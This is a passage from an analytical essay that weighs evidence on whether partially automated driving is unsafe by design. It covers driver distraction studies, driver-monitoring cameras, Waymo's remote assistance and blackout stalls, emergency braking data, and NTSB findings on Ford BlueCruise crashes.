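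However, groups A and B barely used the system. Group B's 25% is roughly nine minutes of distraction in about 36 minutes of driving. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a driver who is drinking coffee may still be looking at the road. Group B's use of phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% of the time to 1.3%.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of weeks 3 and 4 but not of the whole month. When the percentages are weighted by hours driven, only group C was clearly more distracted with the system over the month, at 32% of the time compared with 17% without it. Group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%.

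Group C provided most of the data, but its members did more highway driving than the others and used a version of the software with stronger warnings to hold the wheel. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard mainly about its limits. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. If the training mattered, that would modestly support teaching drivers what the car can't do, although groups A and B had still become more distracted by the third week.

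### Drivers who stayed ready

The most encouraging evidence comes from people who already owned a Tesla. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied recordings of drivers using Autopilot. They found about 8,700 "tricky situations" among 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off. Drivers anticipated the trouble in 90.6% of these situations and responded quickly once it arose in 4.5%, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the website Slashdot. The other 4.9% didn't fit either category. No driver responded slowly or missed the problem in any of the situations.

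The cars covered 323,384 miles, much more than in the IIHS trials, and 34.8% of those miles were on Autopilot. Drivers faced 8,700 tricky situations, about one every 13 Autopilot miles, and responded slowly in none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the highest plausible rate is therefore about 3 slow responses in 8,700 situations, or one in 37,500 Autopilot miles, if these drivers and situations are typical.

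They may not be typical, because the researchers looked for problems only where Autopilot had been switched off. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, the car started only 0.5% of these disengagements. In nearly all the others, the driver chose to take over, which someone absorbed in a phone is unlikely to do. If a driver missed a problem and the car handled it anyway, the study did not count it. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded. Still, drivers who had lost track of the road would sometimes have taken over late, and the researchers found no late takeovers.

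A later analysis of MIT's Tesla recordings examined drivers' gaze around 290 driver-initiated disengagements. Electrek reported a noticeable decrease in attention with Autopilot on, and InsideEVs reported that drivers looked away from the road more and made fewer driving-related glances. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since drivers may look away on easy stretches and look back when they see a junction or road works coming.

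If so, premise 4 is too strong for problems that drivers can see coming, because they can catch these by watching on and off. That isn't enough if the car suddenly steers towards a wall on an easy stretch, where a driver who watches this way is most likely to be looking elsewhere.

Automation might even make some drivers more aware. Loveday (2021), in *IIHS*, described research by the institute suggesting that Level 2 systems could increase awareness, contrary to its previous warnings. The low rates of distraction in groups A and B during their first two weeks with Pilot Assist are consistent with this, at least for new users.

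In the 2026 study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the driving assessors in a mock Level 3 car almost always kept watching the road, though one briefly checked his phone. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because they thought the large gap the car was leaving would annoy other drivers.

One assessor attributed his alertness to his job, and another admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. The assessors also had little chance to get bored, because each received a takeover request about every seven minutes. There were 88 requests in all, and sessions averaged 73 minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that with so many interruptions, it may take less effort to keep paying attention than to keep switching back and forth. This fits Endsley's trade-off, since drivers have a good reason to watch when requests are this frequent. The study provides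 little evidence about how drivers would behave if requests came once a month.

Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from how long people had used the system and why. The Volvo drivers were volunteers who borrowed a car for four weeks. The Tesla owners had chosen and paid for theirs, and may have known its weaknesses better. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which new Level 2 users reported that, after prolonged use on real roads, they did other things more often and felt less uncomfortable about not watching closely. Assessors might change in the same way, but an hour is too short to find out.

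### Cameras that watch the driver

Car makers have tried to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Many early systems had a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel, a sign that someone was holding it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to such systems responded over a month to the attention reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

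The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. IIHS reported that in about half of these, drivers had a hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, including 12 lockouts for a single driver.

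Between the first week and the fourth, escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, while initial reminders rose by 26%. Drivers also spent more time looking away, or with both hands off the wheel, in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the warning by nudging the wheel.

A camera check is harder to pass. The camera usually sits behind the wheel or near the mirror and uses infrared light to work in the dark. Software estimates which way the head is turned, where the eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed. The car can then warn a driver who has been looking down for several seconds or seems to be falling asleep. This system would have detected that the man searching for his laptop wasn't watching the road.

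How well driver monitoring works depends on the car. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. In systems that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. A system should refuse to switch on in these conditions, or alert the driver if it is already on. None of the 14 systems met all the requirements, though Ford's came very close. The tests did not measure whether the systems make their owners more attentive.

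Even a perfect camera measures only what the driver's face and body are doing. Mueller and colleagues write that no technology on the market can determine "what a driver is actually thinking". In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) found that distraction, diligence and daydreaming could all lead to failures in a practical monitoring task. A camera can detect many distractions, but a daydreaming driver may be facing straight ahead. A driver who is waiting for the car to brake may be too, like some of the drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track.

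Drivers might also learn to avoid the camera's warnings, just as they learned to nudge the wheel. They could look up for a second whenever a warning was due and then go back to their phones. This would be better than never looking up, but in the experiments with traffic clips, people who had one second to look had a poor sense of the cars around them.

Drivers monitored by a camera also don't necessarily believe that they need to supervise. General Motors' Super Cruise uses a camera to check that drivers are facing the road while they drive hands-free. In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey of people who used one of three systems, Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that doing other things while driving was safer with their system on. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who like to do other things while driving may be more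 likely to buy a hands-free car.

Recent studies don't show how much cameras help. Gomaa and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes in their 2025 study but didn't test a car that responded to the tracking data. The car in the Tesla trial, published the same year, had a camera, but Autopilot didn't yet use it to monitor drivers. A convincing trial, which none of these studies ran, would follow the same people for months with camera warnings on and off, and then record who caught an unannounced failure.

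If cameras kept drivers watching, the second half of premise 5 would matter more. Google's commuters all said the car made their journeys less stressful and tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But many of them weren't watching the road as they had promised, so it's unclear how much of that energy they would have had if a camera had made them watch.

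## Designs that do not need a quick human response

After Google recorded commuters climbing into the back seat, it redesigned the car rather than trying to change drivers' behavior. In a 2017 article quoted on DSHR's Blog, John Markoff wrote that the company had abruptly switched about three years earlier from a car that sometimes needed human oversight to a slow one with no steering wheel or pedals. The project later became Waymo, whose current cars still have a steering wheel but don't rely on passengers to take it. The duplication argument doesn't apply to such designs, because it applies only to systems whose safety depends on someone responding quickly and correctly.

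### Bainbridge's rule

Bainbridge thought that the speed of a failure, and the cost of shutting the process down, should determine who responds to it.

| Situation | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The machine |
| Someone has several minutes to work out what is happening | The operator |
| There is less time than that, but more than a few seconds | A highly practised operator, with the machine doing any steps the operator has no time for |
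| There are only a few seconds and no warning | The machine |

In the last case, she wrote, the automatic response has to be reliable "whatever the investment needed". If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. She added that an operator running the process by hand would be no better off, because no earlier change would have prepared them. For the fastest failures, then, even a driver who met every requirement of the duplication argument might be too late.

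The third row doesn't suit most drivers. Bainbridge wanted these operators to practise often on a realistic simulator, and designers to be sure the training covered every category of failure. Car owners rarely get such training.

Her rule doesn't necessarily forbid Level 2, because it leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. Her example of a process that fails within seconds was a nuclear reactor, and people already accept some crashes as part of ordinary driving. But the rule does suggest looking for a better design, such as one that stops the car. Stopping a car is less disruptive than shutting down a power station, and a stopped car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait for help.

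### When the car stops itself

To reach a safe state, a car has to detect that it can't continue and identify which of its sensors, brakes and steering motors it can still use. It then chooses a place it can reach with them, switches on its hazard lights, and slows to a stop. It needs backup equipment to do this, since it can't steer to the roadside if the fault has disabled its only steering motor.

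Stopping in the lane is easier than reaching the shoulder. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 6 seconds and 78 metres. If it instead spends 15 seconds finding gaps and crossing from the middle lane to the shoulder, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 seconds and 530 metres. For most of that time it has to track traffic beside and behind it, perhaps with a broken sensor.

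But when a car stops in its lane, the drivers behind it still have to respond quickly. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 200 will reach the stopped car in ten minutes. As in the earlier braking example, a driver approaching at 110 km/h needs about 104 metres to stop, and a van in front may hide the stopped car until the driver is closer than that. These drivers should be watching the road, so they are better placed to respond than someone absorbed in a film. However, some will be supervising Level 2 systems that can miss a stationary vehicle.

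Stopping on the shoulder takes the car out of this traffic, but there may not be a shoulder in a tunnel or at road works. Where there is one, it may be too narrow or blocked by a broken-down vehicle. Passing vehicles sometimes drift onto the shoulder, and passengers who get out on the wrong side step into traffic. On most motorways the shoulder is still the better place to stop if the car can get there safely.

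A car may also stop before it is fully on the shoulder. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo described a tool for when this happens on a fast road. A specially trained employee elsewhere can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, the car takes about 22 seconds to move 20 metres. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

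Someone in a car that stops itself doesn't need to understand anything while it is stopping. Afterwards they have to decide whether to stay inside, and somebody has to recover the car, but there are usually minutes to do this instead of seconds. However, a car stops itself only for problems it detects.

### When the car asks someone elsewhere

A robotaxi that stopped for good at every oddly placed cone would be safe but useless, so operators employ people whom the car can ask for advice. In Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company compared this to phoning a friend. The procedure, as Waymo described it to Markey, runs as follows:

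1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system matches the request with a free helper who holds a certificate for that type of question.
3. The helper answers a question or suggests a path. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.
4. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
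5. The helper goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car does the driving throughout, so this is remote assistance rather than remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from a distance.

Waymo says that its helpers take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, including the time they spend looking, and that the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Waymo doesn't use helpers to avoid collisions. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find somewhere to pull over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey much the same. If nobody answers, its lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

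The helper can't feel how the car is moving and starts with as little knowledge of the traffic as a driver looking up from a film. But the helper has to answer only one question, and the car doesn't need the answer by a fixed deadline, so premise 3 of the duplication argument fails here. Premise 1 still applies, because a helper with plenty of time can still give the wrong answer.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the clearest example of this. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a helper in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

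The car had acted correctly until it followed the human's wrong answer. Waymo's check on bad advice was little help. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but this car asked about the bus because it was unsure, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. A better design might let the car proceed after a helper's "no" only if its own sensors showed no sign of flashing lights, though this would cause some needless waiting.

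*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the cars use remote advice occasionally or rely on it every few minutes. Markey (2026) then wrote to NHTSA calling for federal oversight.

Markey's staff also criticised delays in sending data between cars and helpers. Average one-way delays were mostly between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a helper is advising a stopped car, because the helper takes seconds to look and answer. It matters more for Tesla, which told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300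 milliseconds. Remote driving again requires a quick human response, because the driver has to react to events as they happen, although the low speed makes mistakes less dangerous.

A shortage of helpers can delay answers far more than the connection does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That works only if few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a helper. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

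If 1,500 cars request help at once, all 70 helpers are free, and each answer takes an assumed 30 seconds, the last car waits about 11 minutes and may have to request help again at the next junction. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled for at least two minutes during the power cut. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and drivers had to swerve around them. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis blocked one another, so helpers may have needed to free them in the right order. A system that treats each car separately can't easily do that.

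A stop that is fairly safe for one car can become dangerous when hundreds of cars stop at once. Waymo told California's regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's staff and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. From July 2026, a California law required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

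Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. The cars then send fewer questions to remote staff, but they will sometimes go ahead where they would once have checked, so the software has to be right more often.

Remote helpers don't watch a car until it asks for help, so they also can't catch silent failures, such as when the car fails to detect a lorry. They suit taxi fleets better than private cars. DSHR's Blog guesses that Tesla's 1.1 million Full Self-Driving customers use the system only 5% as intensively as a robotaxi. At that rate, Tesla would need almost 2,000 remote helpers on duty, even if its cars needed help no more often than Waymo's.

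### When the machine corrects the driver

In automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the computer watches for mistakes. Radar or cameras track what is ahead, and the software estimates the time to a collision. When this time gets too short, the car warns the driver, then applies the brakes itself if the driver doesn't brake hard enough.

Here the computer supervises the driver, repeating part of the driver's perceiving and predicting for as long as the car is moving. According to the duplication argument, a human supervisor must do the same but can't sustain it. A computer doesn't get bored, so it can watch for years for a single emergency. It also doesn't have to judge everything the driver does. Bainbridge recommended that machines guarding against human error should usually check the effects of people's actions, since this makes no assumption about how they chose to do the job.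 Emergency braking, for example, responds only to an approaching collision, regardless of whether the driver took a sensible line through the bend.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police records of rear-end crashes to measure the effect, comparing cars that had the systems with cars of the same models that didn't.

| System | Change in rate of hitting the vehicle in front | Change in rate of such crashes with injuries |
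|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% |
| Automatic braking at low speeds | −43% | −45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | −50% | −56% |

A warning helps only if the driver responds in time, and adding automatic braking roughly doubled the reduction in crashes. The exact differences are uncertain because the systems came from different manufacturers, and people who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully than people who don't. In a later study, Cicchino found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by about 27%. She found no sign that it helped in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

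Braking can make a crash less severe even when it comes too late to prevent it. A car doing 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared for the last second before impact hits at 21 km/h, with less than a fifth of its initial kinetic energy.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and a colleague compared warnings with automatic intervention in a driving simulator experiment, also published in 2007. They studied drivers who misunderstood the traffic around them. Some got a warning, some got an automatic safety action, and some got no help. Both the warning and the automatic action helped, but the warning sometimes failed to keep drivers safe. The researchers took this as evidence against the principle that a person should always have final authority. They also found that automatic action could be less effective because of how people reason under uncertainty. For example, a driver who doesn't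 know why the car has braked might assume a fault and press the accelerator.

It is hard to decide whether a car should let drivers override it. In 2026, a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. According to a news report quoted by DSHR's Blog, police said the driver had been using Full Self-Driving but the accelerator was pressed all the way down, which overrode the system's usual behaviour. A car that ignored the pedal might prevent some crashes like this, but it could also trap a driver who needs to accelerate away from a danger the car hasn't detected.

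Toyota's Guardian would extend automatic intervention from braking to steering and accelerating. Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute, presented it in 2019 as a system that blends the driver's commands with the computer's, much as a fighter jet's flight computer turns a pilot's stick movements into manoeuvres the aircraft can safely perform. Toyota illustrated it by reconstructing a real motorway crash and showing how a car with Guardian could have accelerated out of the way. The reconstruction does not measure how many crashes Guardian would prevent.

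With these systems the driver still needs to understand the traffic as fully as in an ordinary car, but they have been following it all along and don't have to take over unexpectedly. If the computer misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than without it, unless they have come to rely on it. If the computer brakes for something that isn't there, the car behind may hit the driver's car. The driver also can't read or watch a film, so the design lacks the benefit people want from Level 3.

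### What is left of Level 3

A car that can always bring itself to safety doesn't need a driver for safety, and so is close to Level 4. Smith thinks a car's level should depend on what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal-risk condition, it belongs at Level 4. If it just pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't, he considers it arguably Level 3. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal-risk condition. By his test, the Waymos that stalled in junctions were arguably behaving like Level 3 cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) similarly doubts that a car is really in autonomous mode while it is asking a remote person for help.

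Between a car that needs its driver and one that doesn't, the importance of the driver's response depends on how dangerous the automatic stop is. For takeover requests that the driver doesn't answer:

crashes = requests × share unanswered × risk of a crash per stop

A manufacturer can make up for drivers who miss takeover requests by making the car's automatic stop safer. As an invented example, suppose a car makes 50 requests a year, its driver misses 1% of them, the car stops after each miss, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would have 50 of these crashes a year. If the cars could reach the shoulder and this made stopping ten times safer, there would be 5. With the safer stop, drivers could miss 10% of the requests and the total would still be 50.

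The formula leaves out drivers who respond badly. If a car can stop itself safely, a driver who grabs the wheel and steers into the next lane is in more danger than one who sleeps through the chime. The car could reduce this danger by pulling onto the shoulder or into a service area before handing over, so that the driver has as much time as they like to look around.

If a car can stop on the shoulder by itself, the main reason to take over at speed would be to avoid the stop, so a driver who missed the request would usually lose a few minutes. Drivers would find it annoying to stop before every set of road works, though, and rejoining fast traffic from the shoulder has its own risks. If the car can only stop in its lane, a quick takeover still makes the journey safer, and the driver still has to do it correctly. The driver may also have to deal with a burst tyre, unless the car can handle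 that by itself too.

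## Whether partial automation is unsafe by design

The conclusion of the duplication argument is that partial automation is unsafe by design. Critics use "unsafe by design" to mean at least three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incurable: no interface, monitoring or training could make it acceptable | Drivers keep missing failures however good the design | One design whose drivers reliably catch failures |
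| Harmful overall: it causes more harm than driving by hand with modern crash-avoidance systems | More harm per mile, on the same roads, with similar drivers and the same emergency braking | Equal or less harm in that comparison |
| Inferior: an achievable alternative would be safer | Less harm with an alternative that people could really have | No safer alternative within reach |

A Level 2 system might be harmful overall only because its camera is easy to fool, and a better camera would fix that. Another might prevent more crashes than it causes but still be worse than a driverless taxi.

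The claim that the problem is "incurable" is the hardest to test, because it covers designs that nobody has built yet. It also depends on how much risk people will accept, so showing that supervising drivers sometimes miss a failure isn't enough to prove it. Crash records are the most direct evidence of whether a system is harmful overall.

### Level 2 in crash and claims records

A fair comparison for partial automation is a modern car driven by hand, which already brakes automatically in response to many driver mistakes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, compares insurance claims for cars with and without particular features. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), cars with automatic emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, and cars with a larger bundle of features had up to 39% fewer. The bundle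 included adaptive cruise control but not lane centring, so these drivers were still steering.

A drop in claims can overstate the drop in harm. ConsumerAffairs' *Crash-avoidance technology can raise repair bills* reports HLDI figures in which such claims were nearly 40% less frequent but 15% more expensive on average, so total losses from them fell by almost 30%. Emergency braking prevents many minor bumps, so serious crashes make up a larger share of the remaining claims.

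Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined whether Level 2 adds any safety benefit to crash-avoidance systems. She combined police crash reports from 17 US states with odometer readings for model-year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. She counted only the crashes that Level 2 would be most likely to prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. She compared cars that had Level 2 with cars that had only the crash-avoidance system for the same type of crash.

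| Cars and type of crash | Difference with Level 2, on motorways | Difference with Level 2, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle in front | −26% | −43% |
| Nissan, drifting out of lane | −25% | −31% |
| BMW, drifting out of lane | −11% (not significant) | Not significant |

Something about these cars or their owners other than the Nissan system probably explains its apparent benefit on motorways, where both results were on the edge of statistical significance. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been much smaller on slow roads, where drivers rarely use Level 2 and the system can steer only while following another vehicle, but it was larger. Cicchino suspects that headlights contributed, because the difference in drifting crashes on motorways was greater in the dark.

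The study doesn't rule out harm either. Cicchino knew which cars had Level 2 but not whether it was on when they crashed. Suppose drivers use it for a share u of their motorway miles, and that their crash rate with it on is r times their usual rate. Their overall rate, compared with that of drivers who don't have it, is then:

ratio = 1 + u × (r − 1)

For the BMWs, the plausible range of this ratio was 0.68 to 1.17. Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used Level 2 for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average. If the BMW drivers used theirs for 20%, a ratio of 1.17 would mean that the system raised the rate of drifting crashes by 85% while it was on. The range is also consistent with the system preventing all such crashes while it was on. These estimates assume that miles with the system on are otherwise as risky as the rest, which is only roughly true because drivers tend to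 switch it off on bends.

HLDI's earlier studies of the same two makes also found no further reduction in claims from adding Level 2. A comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk, but in another study, more than a quarter of owners with Super Cruise never used it.

Even a perfect system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, drifting and rear-end crashes on interstates made up 6% of the crashes that US police recorded. A system that prevented all of them whenever it was on, and was on half the time, would have prevented about 3% of all recorded crashes.

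David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" in an IIHS release (2024). His colleague Jessica Jermakian said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that IIHS saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control with lane centring, but that people were more likely to be distracted while using it. Harkey was a little more positive in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), where he said these systems can have a safety benefit but may also enable risky behaviour.

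The lack of a safety benefit matters for this argument even without proof of harm. If drivers are more distracted with Level 2 and still don't crash more, the automation may be making up for their inattention, or the extra crashes may be too few to show up in data this diluted. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of when each driver had the system on, over many more miles than the borrowed-car trials covered.

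### Why manufacturers' figures look better

Tesla publishes crash rates with Autopilot on and with only the car's safety systems active. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads whoever is driving. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate, relative to that of all other roads, was therefore:

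(10 / 26) ÷ (90 / 74) = 0.32

A system that did nothing would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes if people used it only on interstates and its crash rate were compared with the rate on other roads. In 2024, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

Ford's claim has a different weakness. The company told The Wall Street Journal that its automation is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention (*Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*), but whether they do is the point in dispute. A driver who pays full attention in an ordinary car with emergency braking is also safer than average.

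Ford added that drivers had covered more than half a billion miles with BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. It reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025. If the mileage and the crashes cover the same driving, which isn't certain, that is about 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In a summary of *The challenges of partially automated driving*, Norman put the US rate for 2014 at roughly one death per 100 million miles. The comparison can't support or refute Ford's claim, because with only three crashes, Ford's true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.8, and the national figure also includes drunk driving, country roads and old cars without emergency braking.

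Some crashes may be missing as well. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash if Level 2 was on within 30 seconds of it and someone died or went to hospital. They must also report it if the car hit someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist, if an airbag inflated or if a vehicle needed towing. But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford filed 35 of these reports up to the end of 2025. The listed source was drivers or their representatives for 16 and data sent by the car for at most two. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that relies on phone calls, even if their cars are equally safe.

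The rule can also leave out crashes that happen because a car usually drives itself. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes how the American football coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years, bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. Statistics that count only crashes with the automation running would classify a crash like this as ordinary driving.

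### What investigators found at Ford and Tesla

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers its investigation of two of Ford's three fatal crashes. Both happened at night in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on drove into a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

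In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway. The Ford's driver had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He had been checking the display for directions to a charging station. He told police that he believed a vehicle was stopped in the lane but had not seen it clearly.

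The software reset its distraction timer whenever a driver glanced at the road, so someone who kept glancing up could spend most of the time looking elsewhere and get few warnings. In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and doing 72 mph through road works with a 45 mph limit. She was probably using her phone, and the camera couldn't tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in line with the road.

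The car depended heavily on the driver to avoid hitting stationary objects. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control stops responding to stationary objects above 62 mph, to avoid braking for bridges and signs. Emergency braking was a separate system, but the NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond its capabilities. Ford therefore knew in advance that the cruise control would fail in this way without warning the driver.

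The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking, go hands-free through road works and set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. It wanted BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on, and asked regulators to set performance requirements for driver monitoring.

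The board did not recommend withdrawing Level 2, so it evidently thinks the problems can be fixed. That is an expert judgement, and nobody has tested a car with all these changes on drivers like these. The crashes also can't show that Level 2 is harmful overall, because people drive into stopped cars without any automation, and the Philadelphia driver might have crashed in an ordinary car.

*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports Ford's reply that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". But a system can work as intended and still be poorly designed. Jacobs describes a trial that Ford ran with GM's Super Cruise before launching BlueCruise. In that trial, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane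 markings disappeared. Ford says it improved its displays and messages as a result and has seen no sign of confusion since the launch.

NHTSA has its own investigation of BlueCruise. NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes the investigations as of July 2026. One concerned crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which Full Self-Driving did not alert drivers to take over. NHTSA had moved it to the "engineering analysis" stage, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Another covered 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. The NTSB has since confirmed that the driver in the fatal crash into a house in Texas had overridden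 the system.

An open investigation doesn't establish that a car is defective, and incident counts without mileage don't give a rate. But the fog investigation concerns the weakest point of Level 2. If the car can't detect that visibility has become too poor for its sensors, the driver has to notice, and fog limits the driver's view too.

### Why there is so little to say about Level 3 crashes

The insurers' studies cover Level 2 cars and driverless taxis, so they don't measure how often Level 3 cars crash. Even a crash-free record would prove little so far, because few people have Level 3 systems and the systems work in the easiest conditions. According to S&P Global, Level 3 in Germany worked only in good weather on approved motorways, and until recently only up to 60 km/h.

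A system has to cover about 300 million miles without a death before there is 95% confidence that it causes no more than one death per 100 million miles. At 60 km/h, that takes 8 million hours. If 10,000 owners each used their system for 100 hours a year, it would take eight years. Deaths are also rarer in slow motorway traffic than on roads in general, so a fair test would take longer.

Less serious crashes would give an answer sooner, but the reporting problem is worse for them. A Level 3 car could contribute to a crash just after the driver takes over, when the automation is off. A useful record would therefore have to cover perhaps the first minute of manual driving after each takeover request, and include the requests that nobody answered.

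The evidence on Level 3 is mostly indirect. Takeover experiments show that most drivers respond well within ten seconds, and the car's automatic stop limits the danger when a driver doesn't.

### What the critics are claiming

Norman's objection is partly that drivers need too long to respond. In his summary of the 2016 paper with Casner and Hutchins, he called the requirement that drivers be ready to take over when things go wrong "very misguided". He wrote that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, and that a car at 60 mph covers about 300 metres in that time.

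A ten-second minimum is too high. On Volvo's test track, most drivers steered around an obstacle that came into full view only three seconds ahead, although they could have spotted it earlier. A more lasting objection is that people stop watching when nothing happens for a long time. Casner and Hutchins think training would help, so they evidently don't consider the problem incurable. Norman preferred full automation, and subtitled a 2015 article "We Need Automation Sooner, Not Later".

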